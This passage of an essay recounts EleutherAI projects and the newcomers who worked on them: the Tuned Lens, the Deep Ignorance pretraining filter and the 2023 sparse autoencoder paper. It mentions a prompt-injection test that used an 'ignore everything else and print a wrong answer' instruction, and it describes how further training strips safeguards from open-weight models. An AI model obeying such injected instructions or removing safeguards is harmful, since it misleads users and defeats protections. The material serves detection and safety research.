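logits = Norm[hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ) + … + Fₙ(hₙ)] W

The logit lens simply leaves the remaining corrections out:

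LogitLens(hᵢ) = Norm[hᵢ] W

By 2021 nostalgebraist was trying the lens on other models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, where it worked badly. Putting the model's last layer back in helped only a little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that even with this fix, the lens gave nothing intelligible before layer 21 of the larger GPT-Neo model. On two other models, BLOOM and the smallest version of OPT, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

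The lens also strongly favoured some tokens over others. In most layers of the same GPT-Neo model, its average probabilities differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and the largest one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

### The Tuned Lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two faults in the logit lens. The corrections that it leaves out do not average to zero, so leaving them out shifts the hidden state in a predictable direction. The layers also encode information in somewhat different ways, and the difference grows with the number of layers between them. The Tuned Lens deals with both by passing the hidden state through a learned affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition:

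TunedLensᵢ(hᵢ) = LogitLens(Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)

The vector bᵢ stands in for the average of the missing corrections, and the matrix Aᵢ translates from layer i's encoding into the one that the unembedding matrix expects. Each layer has its own pair. The model itself stays frozen, and training changes only Aᵢ and bᵢ. If p(v) is the probability that the finished model gives to token v, and qᵢ(v) is the probability from the lens at layer i, training looks for the Aᵢ and bᵢ that minimise the average KL divergence between them:

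E[ Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / qᵢ(v) ) ]

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and E averages over many positions in a large sample of text. The result is zero when the lens's predictions match the model's exactly.

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own final prediction, right or wrong, rather than the token that came next. If they had trained it on that token, the lens could have learned to predict text better than the model did, and nobody could have told whether a good guess came from the model or the lens. They started each map as the plain logit lens and trained it for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of maps for a model takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

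The Tuned Lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and with far less bias, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Maps trained on the base model LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chatbot made from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

A lens could predict the model's output well by using information in the hidden state that the model doesn't use, so good predictions do not prove that the lens shows what the model is doing. Belrose and colleagues tested for this, and the result is probably the best evidence in the paper. They looked for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's predictions, then erased each one from the model in turn and measured how much the model's final output changed. In layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank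 correlation of 0.89. They found none that mattered to the lens but not to the model.

The Tuned Lens had no overall advantage over a simpler method at detecting attacks. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia's largest model nine sets of questions, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded the model's predictions at every layer and passed them to standard outlier-detection software fitted only to normal prompts. This separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five of the nine sets, as did the simpler method, which uses only the hidden state in the middle layer. On the other four sets, the simpler method was clearly better on two and the Tuned Lens on one. The researchers report the comparison fairly and suggest combining the two methods.

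Pythia's checkpoints also let the team record how far into training the largest model settled on its answers to questions from 11 benchmarks. They compared this with how many layers the finished model needed to settle on each answer. On all 11 benchmarks, questions that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers, though the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. The Tuned Lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on eight of the benchmarks.

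### Inheriting an unfinished project

Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed the Tuned Lens early in 2022. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the work stopped. Nora Belrose got involved with EleutherAI after a friend told her about research in the server's channel on how models change during training. EleutherAI writes that her original task was to carry the old idea "across the finish line", so somebody apparently gave her the project. That is closer to what an advisor does than to how the server usually works. The paper came out in March 2023 with Belrose as first author, Ostrovsky second and Biderman seventh. It thanks nostalgebraist for discussions.

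Others had already made the hardest judgement for her as a newcomer, which was whether the problem was worth working on. nostalgebraist had seen that decoding the middle layers was worth trying, and several research teams had since used the logit lens in their own work. The lens failed on GPT-Neo, which gave her a clear problem to solve, and the 2022 group had already worked out a variation that might solve it. The group had stopped for lack of time, not because the idea had failed, and Biderman was still on the server and could explain this.

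Belrose and her co-authors still had to decide what would convince a sceptic. After showing that the new lens made better predictions than the old one, they built a method for finding the directions that mattered and tested those directions on the model itself. This part seems to have been new, since EleutherAI lists work on extracting an interpretable basis, a set of meaningful directions, among the projects that grew out of Belrose's revival. They also chose a strong rival for their attack detector and reported that the rival did at least as well on most of the tests. The Tuned Lens beat the logit lens on most tasks, so a less careful team might have made only that comparison.

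They also had to decide when to publish. Din and colleagues proposed a fairly similar method at about the same time, and Belrose and colleagues left a comparison for later. Phang and colleagues had worried that richer laboratories would take ideas from the server, but the Tuned Lens nearly lost its novelty because it sat untouched while other people thought of something similar. If nobody had picked it up for another year, there would have been much less to publish.

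An unfinished project is a good way into research for someone who can already run experiments but has no question of their own. This one would suit a beginner less well, because most of the remaining work was designing tests. Belrose also worked with others, including two co-authors at the University of Toronto and Boston University, and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, the last author listed on the paper. She also listed an affiliation with FAR AI, a safety research organisation whose page *Nora Belrose* includes a paper on tricking superhuman Go programs into blunders. She wrote that she "definitely couldn't have done" her work without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers, and she now heads its interpretability team.

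### From benchmarks to Deep Ignorance

Kyle O'Brien did one of the plainer jobs on Pythia, running several of the models through standard language benchmarks with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt. He also worked at Microsoft, where in late 2024 he led a study of whether sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features, could help the model resist harmful requests. ML Anthology's *O'Brien, Kyle* lists three further papers from 2024 and 2025, written with established academics such as Marzyeh Ghassemi and Thomas Hartvigsen. In August 2025, O'Brien wrote that he had learned a lot, "mostly from mistakes", in two years of getting into research.

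That month he and Stephen Casper, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of a problem that EleutherAI's own releases had raised. Developers usually add safeguards to a model after its main training, and anyone who has the weights can remove them with a little more training, often in a few hundred steps or fewer. The study tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never read the dangerous material. It focused on biology and measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on fairly harmless topics closely related to biological weapons.

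The team had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. Under the weak filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase, and the team kept those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% of documents were removed in that phase. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

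They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size.

| Test | Result for the filtered models |
|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | About the same as the unfiltered model |
| Biothreat questions, scoring each answer separately | About as good as guessing |
| Further training on biothreat-related text | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times more than the best existing safeguards |
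| Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text | No recovery of the missing knowledge |
| Relevant passage supplied in the prompt | Answered well, so filtering gave little protection |

The last row shows a serious weakness, because people increasingly connect models to search engines. Adding an existing safeguard helped, but none of the defences the team tried survived when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They suspect that a real attacker would struggle more to collect good text than to get computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

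The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, needed repair because a model could get 46% of the questions right by always choosing the longest of the four options, so one that knew no biology could look dangerous. The team discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For a second version, with 1,076 questions, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. O'Brien's work on these problems led to both versions. EleutherAI's members had learned from MMLU how much a score depends on how the question is asked, and O'Brien had started by running such benchmarks on Pythia.

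Problems remained even with the repaired questions, and the team published a failure along with its successes. The researchers had expected training on deliberately false biology to protect a model further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. False facts should not teach a model true ones, so O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the fake documents had made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

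### How much the open projects contributed

The open projects gave all three people a real task to work on with other researchers, which is hard to get outside a laboratory, and a record of their work. The Pythia paper describes what each of its 13 authors did, down to who drew the plots and who wrote the documentation, so an employer could see what Khan and O'Brien had contributed. Such a record matters more to someone without a research degree than to a doctoral student, whose advisor can write a recommendation letter.

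But none of the three is a good example of learning research from a chat server alone. Khan had his university laboratory, Belrose had FAR AI and a Berkeley co-author, and O'Brien had Microsoft and several academic collaborators. All three also did well, and nobody has counted the people who offered to help with the same projects without success. Khan might well have become a researcher without Pythia, though he would probably have worked on something else.

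Money and time for this work came mostly from outside EleutherAI. O'Brien had contributed to EleutherAI's research for more than two years before he took up a fellowship in the summer of 2025 with ERA, a Cambridge programme for people early in their careers. The fellowship partly funded his work on *Deep Ignorance*, and that October he called it "my gateway into pursuing AGI safety research full-time". Geodesic Research, a British nonprofit that works to make models safer during their main training, says he joined through the fellowship.

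All three people also started from somebody else's question, and Biderman was involved each time. She conceived Pythia, helped develop the Tuned Lens, and supplied the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, which she also helped advise. The server assigned no supervisors, but in these projects she did much of a supervisor's work by choosing problems worth solving and finding people to work on them. A newcomer who joined a project without someone like her would have had a very different experience.

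Some of the other senior people had conventional training. Khan and O'Brien co-wrote a 2025 paper on memorisation whose last author was Naomi Saphra. In EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra*, she recalls moving from Johns Hopkins to Edinburgh during her doctorate because her advisor had moved there. She could no longer type and had to dictate her code, which was slow, so she avoided questions that others were racing to answer and worked on ones that interested her and that nobody else was asking yet. An open project can expose newcomers to this kind of judgement about what to work on, but someone usually has to have acquired it elsewhere first.

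O'Brien has since had to make such choices himself as the leader of Geodesic's research on this kind of training. He and his colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from a model's training text to see whether a model trained without descriptions of misbehaving AI would behave better. The filtering helped modestly, but adding artificial text about well-behaved AI helped far more. O'Brien explains that they therefore did not make filtering a central recommendation, although he had spent the previous summer working on it.

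## The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper: open collaboration with a mentor's idea

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben spent about four months of 2023 testing a way to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They posted results as they went and discussed them in a channel on EleutherAI's server, where contributors had also joined the Pythia and Tuned Lens work. The server did not assign anyone a supervisor, but they had one in Lee Sharkey, who had helped develop the idea they were testing.

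### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers want to explain a neural network one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing that it is active.

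In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described a possible explanation called superposition. A network may need to represent far more features of its input than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons, and the overlaps between patterns cause little trouble as long as only a few features are active at once. Huben's beginner's guide to the idea, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, gives the example of a model that answers "prince" because its activity combines three features, royal, male and young, with strengths of 2, 0.5 and 3. A researcher sees only the combined activity and has to work out which features produced it.

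### A loss with two terms

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy its input to its output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, charged theirs for every feature it used, so that it had to describe each input with only a few. Let x be a language model's hidden state at one layer for one token. The autoencoder works out a strength for each feature in its dictionary, then rebuilds the input from those strengths:

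c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one feature's direction, with length 1. The vector b acts as a set of thresholds, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature stays off unless the input points strongly enough in its direction. Training adjusts M and b to minimise this loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the input and the copy. The second is α times the sum of the strengths, where the researchers choose α. If α is zero, training doesn't push the autoencoder to be sparse, and if α is too high, nearly all the strengths become zero.

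Suppose that x is only two numbers long, (3, 4), and that the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With α set to 0.1, three possible descriptions compare like this:

| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third only | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third only, slightly weaker | 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

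The first two descriptions both copy the input perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single feature. The last row shows that the autoencoder can lower its loss a little further by understating the feature's strength, a side effect Sharkey later listed among the method's faults. A reader who had thought the penalty was exactly right changed their mind after working through a similar example.

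### Tests on two Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues ran most of their tests on the hidden states of the Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so volunteers could use the method.

They first had to decide whether a feature meant anything, and for this they used a scoring method that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. GPT-4 read five passages in which a feature was strongly active and wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on each token of ten other passages, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19,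 so some of the descriptions predicted activity poorly.

The team compared 150 features from their dictionary with 150 from each of four alternatives. The individual numbers in the hidden state and random directions served as simple controls. The other two were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. The autoencoder's features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about as good as ICA's, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

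Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring method was partly to blame. They argued that features near the output may be best understood by their effect on what the model writes next, and they had given GPT-4 no information about that effect. As an example, they showed a last-layer feature that clearly predicts closing brackets. The argument is reasonable, but one hand-picked feature can't show that the average feature in that layer was any good.

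In their second test, the team checked whether the features affected the model's behaviour. After a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should write "Bob". The team ran the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the strength of each feature. They then ran the original sentence and replaced its feature strengths with the saved ones, a few features at a time, until the predictions moved towards those for the Vanessa sentence. In layer 11 of the larger model, this took fewer replacements and smaller changes than with PCA. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that the penalty mattered. They did not try ICA here, though it had been the strongest alternative in the first test.

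The dictionaries also lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the hidden states in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### Where the idea, the money and the help came from

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had published the basic method in December 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, while working at Conjecture, the company that Connor Leahy left EleutherAI to run. They made artificial data from features they had chosen and checked whether an autoencoder could recover them. It could, which slightly surprised them. Their results on a small language model were so different that they couldn't tell whether they had found real features. They published anyway so that other people could start work.

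The report also shows newcomers how experienced researchers decide whether to continue. In its last pages, the three considered whether the project was worth more time, because extracting features from a large model might cost more than training it had. They decided that the remaining problems looked solvable.

Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s to explain cells in the visual cortex, another group had applied a similar method to a language model in 2021, and Anthropic had suggested trying it in its paper on superposition. The report's main contribution was to show that a very simple version of the method worked on artificial data.

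Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the newcomers had to write their own. By June 2023 they had reproduced the experiments on artificial data and released their code with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which sets their charts beside the originals. Like the GPT-3 replicators, they had a published result to check against. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné provided some of the code for generating data. They began before the mentored fellowship MATS started that summer and planned to continue in the weeks leading up to it.

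MATS supported only one of them, Cunningham, as a fellow, and its page for the paper lists no one else. In the acknowledgements, the team describes the programme as a great help. Riggs had a grant from the Long Term Future Fund and Huben had one from Open Philanthropy. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, a safety organisation, later wrote that he had supervised the project.

EleutherAI supplied the models, the training text, a place to talk and computing power donated by CoreWeave. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Nora Belrose discussed the design of experiments with the team, and Stella Biderman and Leo Gao commented on drafts. OpenAI gave credits to pay for the scoring. The team had to find most of this help themselves.

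Ewart came closest of the five to being a newcomer without credentials. Ewart began a mathematics degree at the University of Bristol in September 2022 and had just finished the first year when the paper came out. The "Bristol AI Safety Centre" listed as an affiliation was a small student group that Ewart helped to run. But Ewart had been programming for years and had written a compiler and a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs). Cunningham, Riggs and Huben did not mention any degrees in the paper or the project posts, but they may have had some.

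Sharkey both gave and received corrections. In the first report, he had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary. This weakened the penalty as the dictionary grew and made good settings harder to find. He later called this "pretty silly" and recalled that Riggs had spotted the problem while working on the 2023 paper. Riggs could spot it because he was running the experiments himself, and a student who only read the report would probably have copied the mistake.

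### What readers caught

In July 2023, two months before the paper, the team published a disappointing result. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reported that their features in the hidden state of layer 2 scored no better than the individual numbers in it. The post put this result first and then explained why it was probably misleading. Some of those numbers stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of figures. A vague description like "numeric values" can then distinguish an active passage from a random one without identifying which tokens matter. When the team scored the active and random passages separately, their features scored higher on both.

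The explanation is convincing, but the team looked for a flaw only after the main measure gave a disappointing result, and researchers can easily fool themselves that way. They also suspected that they had trained the dictionary badly. For the paper they used new dictionaries, which clearly beat the alternatives on the original measure in the early layers, so their conclusion no longer depended on the explanation.

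When they announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Scott pointed out that it had no section on related work and that most of the citations in its introduction were to other AI safety groups. Scott listed seven papers on sparsity in neural networks. One of the team replied that having seen almost none of them "suggests a big hole in my knowledge" and promised to add more background. The final version discusses earlier work, cites three of the seven papers, and thanks Scott Emmons for feedback. People who learn research mainly from one community are likely to have gaps like this. A doctoral advisor would normally catch them before anything went online, but here an outsider pointed one out in a few minutes.

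Another reader, Charlie, asked whether the team had tried ICA and offered to find an undergraduate to do it if they hadn't, then noticed that it was already in the paper. An author replied that the comparison was weak because the team had not found a version of ICA that ran on graphics processors. They had used a slower one on about a million examples, between 10 and 50 times fewer than the autoencoders had. The author accepted that ICA might do better with more data and said they would like to see someone try.

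The team had already improved this baseline a good deal. In July they had given ICA only 65,000 examples. For the paper they used about 4 million for the hidden state and 1 million for the neurons, while the autoencoders got 5 to 50 million. The ICA numbers are in a footnote, and few readers would have given them proper weight, so the exchange helped by drawing attention to the problem. But the comparison in the paper is still unequal, which matters most in layer 4, where ICA matched the autoencoders despite having less data.

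The author also argued in defence that ICA cannot find more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so it would miss the rare ones however much data it had. This is true but doesn't help much here, because the test averaged the scores of 150 features from each method, and finding more features did not earn a higher score. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that small dictionaries scored about as well as large ones. Finding more features lets an autoencoder describe more of a model than ICA can, which is a separate advantage. Charlie did not take the point further.

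In a list of future projects in *Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Ewart raised the bigger question behind the one about ICA, which was how anyone could know that a feature was good. They wished for "a clean, objective measure of interpretability". They invited researchers to join them on EleutherAI's server, and at least one reader said they would join.

### Anthropic's version, weeks later

On 4 October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used almost the same method. Three days later Huben compared the two papers in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

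| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Models studied | Two Pythia models, with 6 and 24 layers | One model with a single layer |
| Parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Part of the model | Mainly the hidden state | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Examples for training autoencoders | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |

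The volunteers had studied larger and more realistic models, but Anthropic had studied its tiny one much more thoroughly. Anthropic used at least 160 times as much training data and published a page where anyone could browse the features. Its team could also make the model write Arabic by keeping one feature active.

More data and a better technique both helped. Cunningham and colleagues had struggled to train dictionaries on neurons because many of the features never became active. In some cases fewer than half were usable. The volunteers correctly saw that the next step was to restart these "dead" features, and wrote that they planned to do so in future work. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already done this by resetting dead features during training to match examples that the autoencoder was copying badly.

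Anthropic's researchers had also spent a long time trying to train models without superposition, and concluded that this would not work because a neuron can still do better by responding to several things. A volunteer group with a few months and small grants could hardly have spent that long on a failed approach, so Sharkey's choice of a single promising method helped them a lot. Trenton Bricken and colleagues credited him and his co-authors with focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was treating them as one option among several. Bricken had also commented on Conjecture's report and had replicated its toy experiment by June 2023, and Ewart mentions coordinating with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

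Huben thought both teams were pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, since their results helped confirm each other. But the volunteers did not always get the credit. A reader who reviewed Conjecture's report for LessWrong at first mistook the earlier work for a reproduction of Anthropic's. Sharkey pointed out the dates, and the reader apologised.

The two papers also got different kinds of scrutiny. The volunteers' paper went through peer review and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Anthropic published its paper on its own website and invited outside researchers to respond. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained his own autoencoder on a different one-layer model and confirmed the main results. Running the experiment also let him discover that more than half of his features were hardly ever active, and that almost all of these were versions of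 the same feature.

### How the method has held up

Larger groups soon took over the work. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, now including Cunningham, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and cites the volunteers' paper first among those that had shown the method's promise. EleutherAI worked on lowering the cost of scoring, and estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods.

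Some of the earliest serious doubts came from the people who had developed the method. Looking back on the 2022 report, Sharkey wrote that sparse autoencoders probably do not find the features that matter most to the model's workings, and that they divide things too finely. In March 2024, Huben reported on his blog, *From AI to ZI*, that he had tested them on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers already had a list of facts about the board that the model ought to represent, so they could check the results, which is rarely possible. The autoencoders found only 9 of the 180 facts. Another team replied that it had got very similar results and now saw no need to write them up.

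Huben raised the same problem about Anthropic's larger study. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, he argued that nobody had shown the method could find a specific feature a researcher wanted, such as one relevant to safety. He also thought the feature names were misleading. By his rough reading of a graph, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature clearly concerned the bridge in less than 10% of the cases where it was active. *EIS XIII* (2024) accused Anthropic of overselling its results and leaving out earlier research on how such interpretations can mislead.

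*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) showed that autoencoders can get high automated scores even on language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Cunningham and colleagues had used random directions as a control, but always inside a trained model. They would have needed to test an untrained model to discover this, which would have taken little extra work because they already had the code and Pythia's checkpoints include one from before training.

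In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), other researchers tested whether the features were useful for probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to answer a question about the text. They chose the best probe for each of 113 tasks from a set of standard methods, then added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the set. The selection procedure picked the new probes on 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. These tasks had plenty of balanced data, and the paper notes that the autoencoders had little to add under such easy conditions. Even so, this is a poor result for a method meant to find the model's real concepts.

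Sharkey also co-authored a 2025 conference paper, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", listed on Durham University's *Patrick Leask* page. It concluded that sparse autoencoders do not reveal one correct set of parts. The 2023 paper had contained a hint of this. As the team raised α, the dictionaries became sparser and less accurate quite smoothly, and no setting stood out. The team noted in an appendix that there might be no single right way to divide up a model's activity, and that they would need many more experiments to confirm it.

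Researchers were still finding possible sources of error in November 2026. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a few internal values that are far larger than the rest. It compares ordinary autoencoders with a modified "bypass" version on tasks such as sorting news stories and judging the tone of film reviews, and includes a control using 20 randomly chosen active features. Riggs had described a similar problem in 2023, when he warned readers about outlier dimensions that are highly active on most tokens. He treated them as a nuisance to allow for when searching for features.

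Many people still use the method. Anthropic published improvements to it in January 2025, again with Cunningham's help, and Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists many recent papers that build on the method or question it. Cunningham and colleagues had hoped their work would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which might one day guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. The later results make that goal look much further away, but sparse autoencoders are still a reasonable tool for exploring what a model might be doing.

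In 2023, readers' comments mostly improved the execution. They took a few minutes to write and led to better citations and a franker account of the ICA baseline. Testing the research direction required training more autoencoders for new experiments, such as Huben's on Othello and the later one on random models. Public code made such experiments easier, and some were posted on the same forums, so open research did eventually test the direction. But that took between six months and two years, and by then large companies had invested heavily in the method. An advisor might not have been quicker, since Sharkey had supervised the project and published his doubts only afterwards.

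Riggs has since switched to working on tensor networks, which he hopes will lead to language models that perform about as well as ordinary ones and are easier to interpret from the start.

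## Why volunteers left in 2022, and the return of mentors

EleutherAI's server was busy again when Hoagy Cunningham's team began posting there in 2023. The year before, EleutherAI had almost stopped producing its own research. In April 2022, two months after releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, the group entered what it later called an "identity crisis". It lasted until July, and members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

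### The lull

Several leaders left for paid work at around the same time. Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, and Louis Castricato founded CarperAI, which trained language models on human feedback. OpenAI hired Leo Gao, the server's third founder, and Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with experience of text-to-image models. Stability let them publish their work, but their research gradually moved off the server. Stella Biderman stayed, though by mid-year she was heavily involved in BigScience, a large research collaboration that worked in an invitation-only chat group.

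People had come to the server to be near research. As the leaders moved their research elsewhere, the remaining active members joined outside projects too, which gave people even less reason to stay. EleutherAI calls this a vicious cycle. The main project it led as an organisation in those months was a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a text-to-image method its members had built in spring 2021.

Newcomers probably lost the most, although EleutherAI does not discuss them. When a doctoral student's advisor moves, the university has to arrange something, and Naomi Saphra was able to follow hers to Edinburgh. But when the person who helps a newcomer most on a server with few mentors takes a job, the newcomer gets fewer answers. Newcomers could still read the old channels, Gao kept contributing to discussions of AI safety, the reading groups continued, and Leahy promised to be around for advice, but there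 were fewer new experiments to discuss.

Some of the time spent elsewhere ended up helping EleutherAI. At BigScience, Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf and Lintang Sutawika, who both went on to work on Pythia, and Colin Raffel, who later joined EleutherAI's board. Schoelkopf wrote that she had more or less fallen "backwards right into the best opportunity I'd ever get".

Phang and colleagues published a paper on EleutherAI's methods in October 2022, a few months after the lull. They wrote that EleutherAI had succeeded beyond its early members' wildest expectations. They acknowledged that initially keen volunteers might drift away, deliver work late or never deliver it. But they did not mention the lull or that most of the leaders had gone, which a group thinking of copying the model would have wanted to know. They also described CarperAI as a laboratory within EleutherAI, but by early 2023 EleutherAI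 was listing it among three groups that had left.

### Boring work and expensive skills

Leahy and Biderman each concluded that a volunteer server could not continue as it was. According to EleutherAI, Leahy complained that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Biderman objected that EleutherAI taught people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to use those skills for free.

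Leahy's problem, that volunteers neglect tedious work, would exist even if nobody left. A person paid to clear the disk during the GPT-NeoX-20B run, for example, would probably have remembered to do it. Biderman's problem was that volunteers had rent to pay and companies were offering them jobs, so people would still have left if all the work were fun.

Boring work can be a fair exchange for a newcomer. Laurence Golding spent his first month scraping and cleaning data, and got an education and authorship of a paper in return. The exchange gets worse as newcomers improve, because they have less to learn from the dull tasks and can earn more elsewhere. A server that pays nobody will therefore tend to lose people at about the point when they could start teaching others. Universities lose their doctoral students too, but they pay advisors to stay and teach new ones.

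The people who left would hardly have called their time on the server a failure. Wes Brown, who already knew high-performance computing, came to GPT-Neo looking for AI storytelling software. He helped set up the network that connected the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B, and went on to a career in machine-learning infrastructure. The server gave him useful experience but had no way to employ people like him afterwards.

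The shortage of reliable people also affects how project leaders treat beginners. Scotti's *How to structure open science collaborations online* draws on volunteer projects at MedARC, a medical AI group started by a former EleutherAI member. He warns leaders against spending hours on volunteers who then disappear, and against neglecting the research to mentor enthusiastic novices. He advises giving important tasks to people who have proved themselves and sometimes assigning two people to the same task in case one vanishes. A newcomer should sit in on a group call and then get a small, low-priority trial task, such as reproducing an analysis. Until they finish it, the leader should refuse private calls to explain the code.

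This is sensible advice for finishing papers, and Scotti reports that projects run this way got into two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It is less good for learning research, because people get the least important work and the least help when they are new. A leader with a paper to finish can hardly be blamed for that, but beginners therefore need someone whose job, at least for a while, is to help them.

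### Projects first, then salaries

Biderman had job offers from companies that build language models, but did not think it right to stop working on open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 planning how to reorganise EleutherAI as a non-profit institute. She thought the main problem was that people had stopped doing work organised on the server, so she began with the projects.

Biderman opened a channel for Pythia and persuaded Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run their ongoing projects on the server. Komatsuzaki was trying to improve T5, a Google language model, and Crowson was working on image generation. Biderman then helped current and former core contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part-time. Much of the support came from Stability AI, which had hired away most of the image researchers.

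Biderman brought back experienced people with work to show, rather than recruiting beginners, and expected others to follow. Some did, including Nora Belrose, who came because of research in one of the new channels. By early 2023 nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel was so crowded that EleutherAI set up a new section of the server for them.

EleutherAI credits the plan for the recovery, and the timing fits. The projects, part-time pay and better publicity all came within a few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November, which would have brought new people to almost any public server about language models.

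EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It wrote in its announcement that the biggest obstacle had been asking people to do research on top of a forty-hour week, which was "unsustainable for most contributors". More than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran the institute, and Leahy sat on its board.

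Biderman told The NonProfit Times that full-time employees would make longer projects possible. She had been doing two jobs herself. LBC Group's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* describes her as an AI researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. It also lists the cloud company Lambda Labs and the technology investor Nat Friedman among the backers.

Salaries made it easier to stay, but people still had reasons to leave. According to Lucido's *The EleutherAI Institute*, which summarises a 2024 tax filing, the institute paid its lead researcher $165,000, its lead engineer $125,000 and another researcher $104,000. Those are good salaries, but well below the hundreds of thousands of dollars that Biderman said people with these skills could earn.

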